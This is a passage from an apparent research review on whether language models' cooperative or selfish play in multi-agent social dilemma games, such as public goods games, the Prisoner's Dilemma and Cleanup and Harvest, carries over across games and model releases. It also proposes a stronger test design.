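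Whether agents are similar is much less clear. Some evidence suggests that labels are stable within a single game. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), two models take turns either to pass or to end the game and keep 75% of a shared resource. If neither ever ends it, they get nothing in one version and half each in the other. The choice of model affected behaviour more than the version of the game or the type of prompt did. But models from the same family also differed, so a label given to one release may not fit the next. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split, and no other model played as cooperatively.

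Larger changes to the game often change the label. GPT-4o never contributed 5 tokens or fewer in the seven-player public goods game, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s three-player game. The three-player game lasted one round, had no rewards or punishments and came with a selfish instruction, and we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. In Malenfant's controlled test, Fable 5 nearly always made sacrifices for a scripted partner. In the full game, where both agents chose freely, it paid the fee to help in only 5.6% of cases when the fee was 0.15 and never when it was 0.40.

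A method that produces cooperation in one game may fail in another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. These scores could induce cooperation in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but doing so became very difficult in a public goods game with more players.

*OpenSocialJax* allows a more direct comparison, because the same eight models played both games with similar instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both, but among the other models, cleaning in Cleanup poorly predicted play in Harvest. Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning in Cleanup, but in Harvest it stripped its orchards early and had the lowest return of the eight models. GPT-6-Sol cleaned less and less in Cleanup but had the second-highest return in Harvest. Even Claude's agent was inconsistent when it joined a mixed team, where it kept cleaning but no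 longer held back when harvesting.

Eight models and two games are too few to conclude that cooperation doesn't transfer. A stronger test would give many models the same instructions in many games, make sure that each model can carry out both the cooperative and the selfish policy, and check whether the models that cooperate most in one game also do so in the others. It would need games in which some models cooperate more than others. In the one-shot games in *CoopEval*, nearly every recent model defected, so the results of one game could hardly help predict how those models would rank in another.
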